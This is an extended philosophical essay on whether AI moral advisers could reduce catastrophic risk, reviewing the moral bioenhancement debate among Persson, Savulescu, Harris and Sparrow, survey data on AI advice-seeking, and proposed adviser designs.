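# Could AI That Improves Human Morals Reduce Catastrophic Risk?

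## What the proposal is and what it would have to achieve

Moral enhancement is an intervention meant to improve people's motives, moral judgement or conduct. Philosophers have debated it since the late 2000s, focusing mostly on drugs, brain stimulation and genetic change, which are together called moral bioenhancement. In *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced*, Persson and Savulescu (2017) argue that humanity may not survive its own technology unless people become more moral. Nobody has yet found a drug or genetic change that reliably makes them so. But a large share of the public now talks to AI systems every week, and some of those people ask what they ought to do, which gives the proposal a much more practical form. Could an AI system that many people consult make them less likely to cause a catastrophe, join in one, or tolerate one?

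Talking with a chatbot may leave people slightly more willing to do harm, slightly less willing, or unchanged. The proposal is to deliberately make that influence a good one, for enough people and by enough to reduce the chance of disaster. Those people could include a laboratory technician who can culture a dangerous virus and talks to a chatbot most nights about a grievance against the world, an air force officer with doubts about an order, or a voter who wonders whether to care about people born in 2150.

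### What moral enhancement changes, and by what means

Berber (2025), in *AI-Aided Moral Enhancement*, gives a typical broad definition: any intervention that aims to improve a person's moral capacities and so leads to better motives and behaviour. This covers motives (what a person cares about, such as the welfare of strangers), judgement (what they conclude is right in a particular case) and conduct (what they then do). People often do well on one of these and badly on another. Someone can care about strangers and still reach a bad conclusion about which policy helps them, or reach the right conclusion and do nothing.

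Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, sort human failings in a similar way. People overlook relevant facts. They make judgements that clash with their own principles, as when racist intuitions distort the verdicts of committed egalitarians. And even when their judgement is sound, they may fail to act on it because of weakness of will or even low blood sugar. As a remedy, Giubilini and Savulescu propose an artificial moral adviser, an AI system that helps a person decide what is right. Such a system clearly addresses missing facts and inconsistent judgement, but it is less clear how much it would help with weakness of will.

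Persson and Savulescu use the term more narrowly, counting only a stronger motive to do right for its own sake. By their definition, swimming lessons make a person better at rescuing people but not morally better, and someone who behaves well only to escape punishment isn't morally better either. This is too strict for the purpose of preventing catastrophe, since a city survives equally well whether a would-be attacker held back out of compassion or fear of prison. Motive still matters indirectly, because fear of prison doesn't deter an attacker who expects to get away with it or die in the attack.

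The oldest means of moral enhancement are education, upbringing, social norms and law. Advocates of bioenhancement find these slow and inefficient, and want to act on the brain directly. Berber treats AI as a separate category because it normally involves no intervention in the body. The user reads or listens to advice and can ignore it. Berber also points out that the philosophers' proposals describe tools that should be built, and knew of no existing tool made specifically for moral enhancement. People use general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, which will discuss a moral problem if asked but which their makers did not design for this purpose.

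Berber also distinguishes "narrow" tools from "broad" ones, following earlier work by Liu and colleagues. A narrow tool points the user to the right decision in the case at hand. A broad one is meant to improve the user's character or reasoning, so that the benefit carries over to decisions the user never brings to the tool. This distinction matters a good deal for catastrophes because somebody planning a massacre is unlikely to ask whether it is permissible. A narrow tool is therefore unlikely to influence such a person, and a broad one would have to reach them earlier, in conversations about something else.

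### Which catastrophes are in question

Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills a large share of humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Better morals could help prevent catastrophes that people cause, but not natural ones such as the eruption of a supervolcano. Human-caused catastrophes fall into three kinds, which involve very different people.

Misuse risk is the part of catastrophic risk that comes from people deliberately using a technology to do great harm. The standard example is a small group, or even one person, who engineers and releases a pathogen. This risk depends on the people most willing to cause such harm, and hardly at all on how moral the average person is. If a million people become kinder but the one with the pathogen does not, the danger stays about the same.

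War between powerful actors is also deliberate, but it deserves separate treatment because the people who order it usually do not want a catastrophe. They want to win or to avoid losing, or they fear that the other side will strike first. Only a few people have real power over the outcome (heads of government, their advisers, senior officers), though they depend on many others who carry out orders or vote for them. Good motives may not be enough to prevent war, because two decent leaders who cannot verify each other's intentions can still frighten each other into one.

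Another kind of catastrophe builds up from many small selfish acts, and climate change is the obvious case. No single flight or steak does measurable damage, and hardly anyone involved wishes to harm anybody. Because the damage depends on the total, this is the kind of catastrophe that a modest moral improvement in many ordinary people could reduce. It is also the slowest kind, so there is time for new attitudes to change laws and habits.

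An AI system could conceivably help with one of these but not the others. A claim that moral enhancement "reduces catastrophic risk" means little until its author specifies which kind.

### How many people ask AI for advice

*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of US adults in a May 2026 survey had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Fewer people ask AI for advice on personal matters. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April poll of 1,082 US adult citizens, 25% said they had done so, and half said they had not and would not consider it.

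*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, gives a somewhat higher figure. It found that 27% of adult internet users had used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, including simple amusement, in the previous six months. Of that group, 53% (about one in seven adult internet users) agreed that they turn to AI for advice on handling difficult situations with other people.

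Requests for moral advice in the strict sense seem to be much rarer. The evidence closest to actual behaviour comes from *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. It classed some 38,000 of these, or 6%, as requests for personal guidance, in which the user wanted to know what to do (for example, "Should I..."). It then sorted these requests into nine domains, including ethics. The four largest were health, career, relationships and personal finance, and the smallest of those four had 11% of the requests. Ethics therefore had less than 11%, which is fewer than about seven in every thousand conversations.

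That figure understates the moral content. Anthropic filed each conversation under its most prominent topic, so a question about whether to leave a sick partner would presumably count as relationships. People rarely say that their problem is a moral one. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how users give up their own judgement to language models, describes conversations of ten to more than two hundred exchanges about spending, dating, drug use and careers, in which users kept asking questions like "am I doing the right thing" and then adopted the assistant's moral framing of their behaviour.

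People who ask AI for moral advice also differ from the general public. In *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026) asked 695 Americans how often they seek moral advice from a chatbot, on a scale from never to once a day or more. More religious people did so more often, and this link was mainly explained by a general habit of asking others for moral guidance. So an AI moral adviser that people choose to use may first attract those who were already wondering what is right.

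### The chain the strategy needs

For an AI system to reduce catastrophic risk by improving morals, all of the following have to hold:

1. The people whose choices bear on a catastrophe use the system.
2. Using it changes their moral judgement.
3. The changed judgement changes what they do.
4. The change lasts until the moment when it matters.
5. The change is for the better.
6. The fall in risk is larger than any new risk the system creates.

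(A system might also work on motives directly, by making its users more sympathetic without altering any opinion they hold. Most of what a conversation can do, it does by way of judgement, so the chain takes that route.)

Some invented numbers illustrate how quickly the effect shrinks along such a chain. Suppose half of the relevant people use the system, it changes the judgement of one user in five, a third of those act differently as a result, and half of the changes last. Then the system has durably altered the conduct of one relevant person in sixty. If risk falls in proportion, a 10% chance of catastrophe this century becomes about 9.83%. If the catastrophe would kill everyone now alive, even that small reduction would save about 14 million lives in expectation, so the proposal could still be worth pursuing. But a new risk of only 0.2 percentage points would cancel the gain.

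The assumption of proportion is crude. One head of government who changes course could matter more than a million voters, while removing one potential attacker achieves little if there are twenty others. The requirement that the change be for the better differs from the rest because it determines whether the effect is helpful or harmful. If the advice is bad, any increase in reach, persuasiveness or durability makes the damage larger.

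Hardly anyone in the debate rejects the whole chain. Some doubts concern who will use such a system. Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026) reports that most people would not prefer ethical advice from a computer, although they warm to it once they see how good it can be, so this general reluctance might fade. The harder doubt concerns those whom the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, the people who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. If they never consult a moral adviser, or ignore its advice, then even a very good adviser would not reduce the risk of misuse.

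Philosophers have long disagreed about whether better judgement produces better conduct. John Harris thinks that improving people's reasoning is most of what they need, and objects that moral bioenhancement would take away the freedom to do wrong. Persson and Savulescu, two of the best-known advocates of moral enhancement, answer that people often know what they should do, and that education and reflection do not easily make them care more about others. An AI system that works by conversation is a form of education and reflection, so their answer is also a reason to expect little from it. Savulescu has nonetheless defended artificial moral advisers, in work with Giubilini. The positions are compatible only because Giubilini and Savulescu give the adviser the more modest task of helping people live up to values they already hold.

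A change in what people say they believe may not produce a matching change in what they do, a problem psychologists call the attitude-behaviour gap. Berber therefore argues that even a tool aimed at character or reasoning must eventually show its effect in behaviour. Conversation logs cannot provide evidence of that effect. Anthropic acknowledges that its transcripts do not show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, let alone how the person acted afterwards. Experiments are also needed to determine how long any change lasts.

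Robert Sparrow has repeatedly challenged the claim that the change would be for the better. In *Better living through chemistry*, he argues that calling an intervention "moral enhancement" presupposes a particular, contested account of what acting morally is. On a loose enough account, alcohol and ecstasy would count as moral enhancers. Sparrow is writing about drugs, but his point also applies to any AI system whose designers choose the values it promotes. Giubilini and Savulescu avoid this problem by letting each user supply the principles, but an adviser that did exactly what they describe would also help a fanatic follow fanatical principles more consistently.

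Sparrow also disputes the final balance of risks, arguing that the enhancers would hold power over the enhanced. Others worry that people who rely on advice would lose their own moral judgement (moral deskilling), or that one set of values would become so entrenched that later correction would be very unlikely (value lock-in). Persson and Savulescu concede that morally imperfect people would have to develop and apply the means of moral improvement, and might misuse them. They call this the bootstrapping problem, but reply that doing nothing is more dangerous.

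A quarter of American adults have already consulted an AI system about a personal matter, and developers trained those systems to respond in certain ways. Deliberate moral guidance from AI should therefore be compared with whatever influence these systems have now, rather than with doing nothing.

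## The case that humanity must become more moral to survive

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu first set out this case in a 2008 paper, expanded it in the book *Unfit for the Future* (2012), and summarised the book in *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced*. It runs as follows:

1. Doing great harm is easier than doing an equal amount of good.
2. Technology keeps increasing the harm that a small group, or even one person, can do.
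3. Human moral feelings evolved for life in small groups with simple tools. They favour people close by and the near future, and barely respond to the number of people who suffer.
4. Knowledge and technology advance much faster than morals.
5. Unless people become considerably more moral, someone will therefore use the technology to cause a catastrophe, or everyone together will drift into one.
6. So people should strengthen two motives, altruism and a sense of justice, by education as far as it works and by moral bioenhancement if it doesn't work well enough.

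The 2008 paper summed up its argument in five claims, all about weapons and the few people who would use them. Later versions give as much space to climate change and global poverty as to weapons. The ease of doing harm matters most to the argument about deliberate attacks, while the limits of ordinary sympathy matter most to the argument about climate change, so one argument could succeed even if the other fails.

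### Harm, help and the spread of weapons

Persson and Savulescu point out that anyone who drives in a city could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but hardly anyone ever gets the chance to save as many, because that takes a threat to many lives and a rescuer in the right place to stop it. They attribute the difference to how complex things work. A living body, for example, depends on countless conditions, so removing any one of them kills it, while keeping it alive requires maintaining them all. The most extreme case is what they call Ultimate Harm, making worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. Nobody can do an equal amount of good, because nobody can guarantee that worthwhile life will go on forever.

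The philosopher John Harris, who is enthusiastic about most other kinds of human enhancement, thinks this is plainly false. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, points to the passenger who overpowered a bomber on a flight to Detroit in December 2009 and probably saved all 290 people on board within moments. Vaccines are a bigger example, because eradicating smallpox still saves lives every year. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, reply that the passenger could save those people only because someone else had endangered them. Eradicating smallpox took a ten-year campaign that had to reach every country, and an attacker could start a new epidemic much faster.

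Harris is right that there is no general law that attack beats defence, but the argument requires only that some weapons give attackers enough of an advantage for a single attack to be catastrophic. That is plausible for an engineered virus that people carry for a week or two before they fall ill. Whether attackers would have that advantage depends on vaccines, detection and laboratory security, and better defences could remove it for any particular weapon.

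Technology also increases the number of people who could attack. Persson and Savulescu mention Australian scientists who accidentally produced a strain of mousepox that killed nearly every infected mouse, and whose study then appeared online. In their 2011 paper, they expect that perhaps millions of people will acquire the power to destroy life on Earth this century, and they list artificial intelligence as one of the means.

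Suppose a million people could each cause a catastrophe, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so each year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63% a year. If moral enhancement halved each person's chance of causing a catastrophe, the annual risk would fall only to 39%. Getting it below 1% would require making each person about a hundred times less likely to cause one.

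So the more widely these weapons spread, the more moral enhancement has to achieve. Harris similarly objects that Persson and Savulescu call for enhancing everyone but expect this only to reduce malevolence, even though by their own account a single remaining attacker is enough to cause a catastrophe. He adds, following the astronomer Martin Rees, that the culprit might be incompetent rather than wicked. Persson and Savulescu accept the point about incompetence and reply that they consider moral enhancement necessary, but not sufficient, for removing the danger. Even "necessary" looks too strong. If governments could keep a weapon out of almost everyone's hands, or if a defence could stop it, the danger would fall without anyone becoming more moral.

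### Moral feelings made for small groups

For most of the last 150,000 years, people lived in groups of no more than about 150, with tools that affected only their immediate surroundings. Persson and Savulescu think that natural selection fitted human moral feelings to that life. People care most about their relatives, their friends and those they meet every day, which made sense when strangers could exploit indiscriminate kindness. They are relieved when a painful operation is postponed by a day, although the delay makes it hardly any less likely. They feel about as much sympathy for one sufferer as for a hundred, even though helping a hundred may require a hundred times as much from them. They feel responsible in proportion to what they personally cause, so people who each occasionally cut across a lawn feel almost no guilt about ruining it together.

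Together, these tendencies explain much of the failure to deal with climate change. In *Moral Enhancement*, a magazine article drawn from their book, Savulescu and Persson compare this failure to the "tragedy of the commons", in which herdsmen share a pasture that can't feed all their animals. They would all be better off if everyone grazed fewer animals. But a herdsman who cuts back alone loses out and saves no grass, because the other herds eat what his leaves. People therefore need to trust others to cut back too, and they trust each other less in a group of billions than in a village.

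Laws could force everyone to cut back, but in a democracy voters first have to elect politicians who will pass them. Optimists about democracy sometimes appeal to the jury theorem, which shows that if each voter is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large group will almost always be right. With 10,001 independent voters who are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Savulescu and Persson point out that the theorem also works in reverse. If a shared bias lowers each voter's chance of being right to 49%, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time.

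Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan dispute that evolution fixed these limits so firmly. They compare hostility to outsiders with the armour that some water fleas grow only if they detect traces of a predator in the water. When people no longer face disease, scarcity and violence, their moral concern widens, as the spread of human rights and animal welfare laws suggests. On this view, prosperity and good institutions can bring about most of the moral improvement needed.

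Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *Moral Hard-Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, reply that this explains racism much better than it explains neglect of the future. Nobody discounts the interests of people born in 2150 because they seem threatening. Favouritism towards relatives also thrives in palaces, where only power and status are scarce. And most wealthy democracies that profess the equal worth of all human beings do not give even the 0.7% of national income that the United Nations set as a target for aid decades ago. Persson and Savulescu concede that social and cultural means of improvement are very important, and that biomedical means may not be the most important.

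The claim that human sympathy is narrow and short-sighted holds up well, but it explains only part of the danger. It explains why ordinary people tolerate harm to strangers and future generations, but not why someone would want to kill millions of them. A would-be mass murderer's problem isn't specifically a lack of concern for the distant future. Even for climate change, more altruism is only one possible remedy, since selfish people will also switch to clean energy once it is cheaper. Persson and Savulescu doubt that better technology would be enough, because people tend to spend the savings on more consumption. That is a good objection for fuel-efficient cars but a weaker one for solar power, because people can use more of it without emitting much more.

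### Does science have to wait for morals?

As evidence that morals lag behind technology, Persson and Savulescu point out how little people have improved morally since Confucius, Buddha and Socrates. They also quote a figure from the psychologist Steven Pinker that seems to count against them. If twentieth-century wars had killed the same share of people as wars in a typical tribal society, two billion would have died instead of 100 million. They answer that weapons have improved even faster, so one outbreak of violence could now kill everyone. Moral and technical progress can't be measured in a common unit, but the argument depends only on the claim that moral progress so far has not made it safe for people to possess these weapons.

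In 2008 they concluded from this that faster science is in one respect bad until effective moral enhancement exists, and that drugs or genetic changes that make people cleverer would speed science up. Fenton (2010), in *The Perils of Failing to Enhance*, objects that moral bioenhancement itself requires a great deal of new science, so slowing science down would also delay it.

Fenton also thinks they undervalue the benefits of science. They had compared further progress to a lottery that almost nobody would enter, with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain. Fenton replies that the gain is small only for people who already live well. For someone with a serious disability, or a farmer whose crops keep failing, it could be enormous. Humanity may also need cleverer scientists to survive, for example to find a way to reverse climate change.

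Persson and Savulescu reply to similar criticism from Harris that they never proposed a halt. They want research to continue, even with the help of cognitive enhancement, and want some of it to focus on making people more moral. They add, though, that technological progress since about the middle of the last century has probably been bad overall, for as long as people cannot handle its products responsibly. Their position is consistent, but if science continues at full speed, the gap between people's power and their morals will keep widening until a way to make them more moral arrives, and they admit that this will quite possibly take too long. Fenton's objection defeats a policy of delay but doesn't weaken the claim that people need to become more moral.

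### Reasoning and the will to act on it

Harris believes that people mainly need to think better. A racist usually holds false beliefs about other groups, and education can correct them. Harris argues that education, public disapproval and changes in the law have greatly reduced racism in a hundred years without any drug. A drug might also weaken the wrong feelings. People would not become morally better by losing their strong aversion to someone who had tortured their family.

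The standard reply is that people suffer from weakness of will. Many sincerely believe that they should give more to the global poor but don't. Harris admits that people are bad at doing what they know they should, and has suggested that they need something like "stiffening the sinews". In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) answer that this can only mean stronger motivation, which they have proposed all along. They add that people still need reasoning to decide whom their sympathy should cover. Oxytocin, the hormone they discuss most, seems to increase sympathy mainly for a person's own group.

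Persson and Savulescu have the stronger argument about weakness of will, but their case for a biological remedy is much weaker. They argue that altruism must have a biological basis partly because women are on average more altruistic than men, but upbringing could also produce such a difference. A biological basis also wouldn't rule out change through education, as they accept. They write that it would be "all well and good" if cognitive means turned out to be enough.

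### Freedom and the God machine

Harris's best-known objection concerns freedom. In John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, God says that he made human beings "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris takes this to mean that goodness has value only if people could have chosen otherwise. A treatment that made wrongdoing impossible would therefore also abolish virtue, and he says he would not wish to sacrifice freedom even for survival.

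Persson and Savulescu answer that people would remain free on either view of free will. If a choice can be free even though earlier causes fully determined it, then a person who does right because a drug strengthened their sympathy is as free as someone who was born kind. If earlier causes cannot fully determine a free choice, then no drug could fully control it. This second argument is too quick, because a drug could leave a person some freedom and still take away a lot of it. In *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, Thomas Douglas, another defender of moral enhancement, makes the simpler point that people may well have the capacity to be good, but temptation often stops them from using it, which leaves plenty of room for help.

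Savulescu and Persson's *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* (2012) introduces a thought experiment to examine how much the freedom to do wrong is worth. The God machine is a supercomputer that monitors everyone's mental states and can alter them within nanoseconds, without the person noticing. It does not prevent tax evasion or petty theft, but when somebody is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, it changes their mind. People who never come close to such a decision live as they did before.

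Savulescu and Persson, who invented the machine, don't count it as moral enhancement, because it gives nobody a stronger wish to do good. They use it to ask only whether the freedom to commit atrocities is worth the suffering of the victims. The machine never makes mistakes and takes away only that freedom, so objections about side effects or excessive control don't apply. Anyone who still objects has to explain why the freedom is worth the suffering, and Savulescu and Persson think it obviously isn't.

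The thought experiment also tests whether people can act freely when they have no alternative. Following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Persson and Savulescu imagine a mechanism in someone's brain that would force the right decision if the person were about to make the wrong one. The person chooses rightly without it, so the mechanism never operates. Persson and Savulescu think this person acts freely and deserves praise, since the mechanism plays no part in the choice.

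Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, replies with two cases. In the first, a government secretly cancels the passport of someone who never tries to travel again. In the second, a seriously ill person has hoarded painkillers in case life becomes unbearable, and a God machine replaces them with sugar pills. Neither person finds out, yet both have lost something. That seems right, but travelling and deciding when to die are freedoms that most people have good reason to want. The examples don't show that the freedom to torture is worth having. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, finds a reading of Harris's objection that may withstand the God machine thought experiment, but concludes that Harris still has to explain why the freedom to fall outweighs the value of moral behaviour.

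Robert Sparrow's objection in *Better living through chemistry* is stronger because it concerns power rather than the freedom to do wrong. He borrows an example from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, in which a slave whose kindly master never interferes is still unfree because the master could interfere at any time. The God machine would make everyone unfree in the same way, including people it never interfered with. Persson and Savulescu have since suggested that an elected assembly could review which acts the machine prevents. Some prohibitions, such as the one on killing innocent people, would be permanent, and the machine would change the minds of any members about to vote to lift them. This would hardly reassure someone worried about domination. The thought experiment makes a strong case that the freedom to commit atrocities has little value, but it offers almost no reason to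 give any real institution the power to remove that freedom.

In 2008, Persson and Savulescu spoke of an enhancement large enough to "ensure" that nobody misuses weapons of mass destruction. By 2016 they spoke of improving motivation, and Harris accuses them of weakening their claim without noticing. The charge is fair, because stronger motives would make that result more likely, but only something like the God machine could ensure it.

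### Who decides, and who may refuse

Sparrow's complaint that "moral enhancement" presupposes a contested account of morality becomes more serious once a government is in charge. The government would have to decide how much altruism people should have and how to weigh it against justice. Either a majority would impose its morality on everyone else or, since the project assumes that ordinary people fall short, a minority would. Sparrow also expects that if scientists claimed to measure who is more moral, somebody would soon propose giving those people more votes, and dictators would claim to be morally enhanced.

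In their reply to Powell and Buchanan, Persson and Savulescu partly avoid the problem of whose morality to promote by proposing to strengthen people's motivation to do what they already *think* is just and beneficial. They believe there is considerable agreement about what that is. But this would also help fanatics, as Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser would. Preventing this takes more altruism and better reasoning, and someone has to judge which reasoning is better.

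Sparrow adds that a society with institutions good enough to be trusted with this technology could probably deal with war and climate change without it. He would rather reduce inequality and stop rewarding short-term selfishness. Persson and Savulescu generally answer such proposals by saying that voters have to want the reforms first. That is a real difficulty, but many societies have controlled some of these dangers for long periods without changing human nature.

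The two sides also disagree about whether anyone may refuse moral enhancement. In the 2008 paper, Persson and Savulescu wrote that it should be obligatory if safe, like education or fluoride in the water, because those who need it most are the least likely to take it. They later stopped taking a firm position, but in 2017 they still did not rule out enhancing people without their consent, especially children, arguing that upbringing and law already involve much coercion.

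In *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*, Rakić and Ćirković (2016) reject compulsory moral bioenhancement. They see three possible futures. Humanity may die out. It may survive under a totalitarian government, because stopping small groups from making pathogens in hidden laboratories seems to require drastic surveillance, and modern technology could make such a regime very stable. Or people may freely choose to become more moral, in particular more concerned with the long term and more respectful of each other's liberty. Rakić and Ćirković consider the loss of freedom a partial destruction of what makes people human, and call the God machine a "police machine".

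Their ideal is a population of "post-persons" who reliably do what they believe is right. They argue that if post-persons thought it right to wipe out ordinary people, doing so would be justified, because post-persons would have better moral judgement. This conclusion conflicts with the plan's aim of saving humanity, and a decision to exterminate everyone else would be strong evidence that the enhancement had gone wrong.

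The bigger weakness is that they don't explain why a would-be mass murderer would volunteer. Persson and Savulescu argued for compulsion because such people wouldn't. A voluntary programme could still help with climate change, where winning over a majority of voters is enough even if millions refuse, but one refusal by a lone attacker may be fatal. To solve that problem, compulsion would have to cover every country, and it would require the kind of power that Sparrow and Rakić and Ćirković fear.

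### How much depends on biology

Most of the argument does not depend on drugs or genes, because harm would be just as easy to do and human sympathy just as narrow if nobody had ever thought of moral bioenhancement. The argument that ordinary people care too little about strangers and future generations holds up best against the objections. The argument about deliberate attackers is weaker because, although the danger is real, a general improvement in morals may do little to reduce it.

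The argument requires biomedical means only on the premise that education and reflection cannot strengthen people's motives enough. Persson and Savulescu support this premise with the slow pace of moral progress and the finding that therapy and reasoning do not make psychopaths care about others. Neither comes close to proving it, because past education was often poor and psychopaths are an extreme case. If the premise is true, it also counts against AI advisers, but there is much less reason to wait for a drug if it is false. Savulescu and Persson themselves left room for "devices to augment moral education", which fairly describes an AI adviser.

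Replacing the drug with a conversation also changes the objections. Harris's worry about freedom is much weaker against advice that users can ignore, and Harris lists computers and the internet among the tools of moral development. Fenton's point that the remedy needs new science also matters less, because conversational AI already exists. Following the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, Sparrow argues that a teacher treats the pupil as an equal, because the teacher must be ready to give reasons and might lose the argument, whereas giving someone a drug treats them as an object. Sparrow would presumably object more to a chatbot that quietly steers its users than to one that, like a teacher, gives its reasons and accepts good rebuttals.

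## The case for AI as the means of moral improvement

Savulescu defended moral bioenhancement, but he was also an early advocate of using software to improve people's morals. Savulescu and Maslen (2015), in *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, proposed an AI that would monitor, prompt and advise people on moral matters, and Giubilini and Savulescu later described such an adviser in more detail. They claim only that it avoids most of what people dislike about using a drug, not that it is better than one. Hardly anyone objects to making people more moral through schools or computers, so critics of moral bioenhancement would have to explain what is wrong with an external tool that anyone can decline to use.

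Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, goes further and rejects the drugs because they would leave people out of their own improvement, whereas Harris had objected that they would remove the freedom to do wrong. A pupil or a therapy patient can notice a change as it happens, think about it, and accept some of it or stop. A drug that makes someone more altruistic works without their having thought about altruism, even if they agreed to take it. Lara grants that a drug for self-control might make a person more autonomous, but doubts that neuroscience will soon be precise enough for that.

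An AI adviser is also easier to correct than a drug, because a user who gets bad advice can ask for the reasons and reject it, and the designers can then change the software. Someone whose feelings have been altered by a drug has to judge the result with those altered feelings. Giubilini and Savulescu make a version of this argument but admit it is incomplete, because a user who supplied the adviser's principles will judge its answers by those same principles.

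Gordon, Cheung and colleagues, in *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement*, consider whether moral improvement through technology is worth less, as reaching a summit by helicopter is worth less than climbing to it. They think this may be true of an imaginary pill that makes people good almost infallibly, but that the worry applies much less to an assistant that leaves the work to the user. The worry hardly matters for preventing catastrophes, because nobody spared a pandemic would mind that the restraint that prevented it took little effort.

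These advantages last only as long as the AI just gives advice, and the proposed designs differ widely in how much they leave the user to decide. Berber sorts them by whether the machine makes the decision, applies the user's own values, or leaves the values open.

### Letting the machine decide

An invented case illustrates the differences. A biologist working on vaccines has found a way to make an animal virus spread easily between people. Publishing the full method would help other laboratories recognise dangerous strains early, but it would also show anyone with a modest laboratory who wants to kill people how to make the virus. She believes science should be open, and she wants to save lives. Her contract also runs out in six months, and she must answer a journal by Friday.

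If the machine decides, she describes the situation, is told to withhold the method, and obeys. *AI Moral Enhancement* (Volkman and Gabriels, 2023) traces the extreme version of this idea to the philosopher Eric Dietrich, who thinks that machines will become so much better than people that humanity should choose its own extinction and leave the planet to them. That would defeat the purpose of reducing catastrophic risk, since human extinction is itself a catastrophe. In milder versions, the machine only overrides or corrects bad decisions.

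Volkman and Gabriels object that people can only tell whether a moral machine is right by using their own moral judgement. If that judgement has weakened from disuse, nobody can catch the machine's mistakes. A machine that reliably followed existing norms could also block moral progress. Such a machine would have advised Rosa Parks to give up her bus seat to a white passenger in Alabama in 1955. She broke the law by refusing, and again by refusing to pay the fine.

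This design nevertheless has one advantage over all the others. It can keep the method unpublished whether or not the biologist has become a better person. But that depends entirely on the quality of the machine's judgement and on her obedience.

### Advisers that apply the user's own values

The "moral AI" of Savulescu and Maslen would watch for conditions that impair people's judgement, such as stress or lack of sleep. It would also take the user through a series of questions, including whether the act would cross a line they had promised not to cross and whether they expect to feel shame or remorse (quoted in O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer, 2022, *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*). It would then recommend an option according to values that the user had picked from a list and ranked.

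If the biologist started answering the journal at two in the morning, the monitor would suggest sleeping first. The prompter might help her remember that she had promised a colleague never to release such a method without a safety review. These functions are the least controversial, since hardly anyone, whatever their values, wants to make a serious decision while exhausted. But they require the system to collect very private information, which O'Neill and colleagues count among the main ethical problems with such assistants.

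Giubilini and Savulescu concentrate on the advice. They model their adviser on philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact, can picture all of them at once, and is impartial, unemotional and consistent. The main difference is that the user supplies the moral principles, so every recommendation has the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". Most people can't state their principles, so the adviser would ask them what they think is right in various situations and infer rules from their answers. Someone who simply wants to be a good Catholic could choose a version that Catholic experts had set up.

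Suppose the biologist wants to do whatever saves the most lives. The adviser estimates that publishing the method would save 2,000 lives through earlier detection, but would add one chance in 100,000 of a pandemic that kills 500 million people. That is 5,000 expected deaths, so it recommends withholding the method. If the added chance were one in 500,000, the expected deaths would fall to 1,000 and it would recommend publishing. She would probably never have done this calculation herself, and it could easily change her mind. But if her principle were that a scientist must never suppress a result, the adviser would recommend publishing in both cases, because it can inform her about the consequences but can't correct a principle that ignores them.

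To stop such an adviser from serving fanatics, Giubilini and Savulescu propose "moral filters", basic limits that a panel of moral experts would help to choose. The adviser would accept a wide range of principles but might, for example, refuse to advise on killing or stealing. They compare this to liberal societies, which let people live by different moralities but enforce a few rules on everyone. A filter this simple wouldn't catch the biologist, who is neither killing nor stealing. To cover her case, the experts would have to decide how much risk a scientist may impose on strangers for the sake of openness, which is the sort of question the design was supposed to leave to the user.

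Critics also doubt that such an adviser would improve anybody. Lara points out that once users have entered their values, they only have to accept or reject the result. They needn't understand how it follows from their values, so without the adviser they would decide just as they did before. As Lara notes, Savulescu and Maslen recognised that their system might encourage deference more than deep reflection. *Limitations of Computational Morality* cites the philosopher Sven Nyholm's related point that using AI to act as if one were more intelligent is easier than becoming more intelligent.

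Moral deskilling would leave users worse off than before. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, who introduced the idea, argues that moral judgement is a skill that needs practice, so people who stop practising will lose it. In Nautilus' *Can AI Help Us Be Better People?* (2023), the philosopher Jon Rueda shares this worry about people who defer to AI and would be especially protective of children, who are still developing their own judgement.

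Giubilini and Savulescu reply that surprising advice makes people think. A user who asks for strictly utilitarian advice may hear that they should give away half their income. They might decide to give a third, or conclude that they aren't utilitarians after all. Either way, they have adjusted their principles and their judgements about particular cases to fit each other, which philosophers call reaching reflective equilibrium. The reply works only for people who argue with the advice rather than simply follow it.

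The biologist may face a decision like this only once in her career, so relying on an adviser for it would hardly reduce her practice at such decisions. But she would bring to it the judgement she had formed on smaller matters, such as when to admit an error or whose name to put on a paper. If software had settled those for her for ten years, she would be badly prepared to decide alone when secrecy rules kept her from consulting it.

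### Holding people to their better judgement

A more recent design is meant to keep the advice personal without letting the user become complacent. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, imagines software that keeps a description of the person its user is and another of the person they want to be, and gives the advice most likely to narrow the gap. When the user rejects the advice, though, the reason can be unclear. In Lang's example, a lapsed vegetarian's host has cooked meat. The adviser suggests declining the dish, and the user answers that vegetarianism isn't really one of their values. The adviser may have misunderstood the user all along, or the user may have changed their mind, or they may be hungry and making excuses.

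An adviser has to accept real changes of mind without indulging the user's excuses. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem and proposes to solve it by "co-reasoning", in which adviser and user must give each other reasons. The more sudden and unexplained a change in the user's values is, the more justification the adviser requires before it updates its description of the user.

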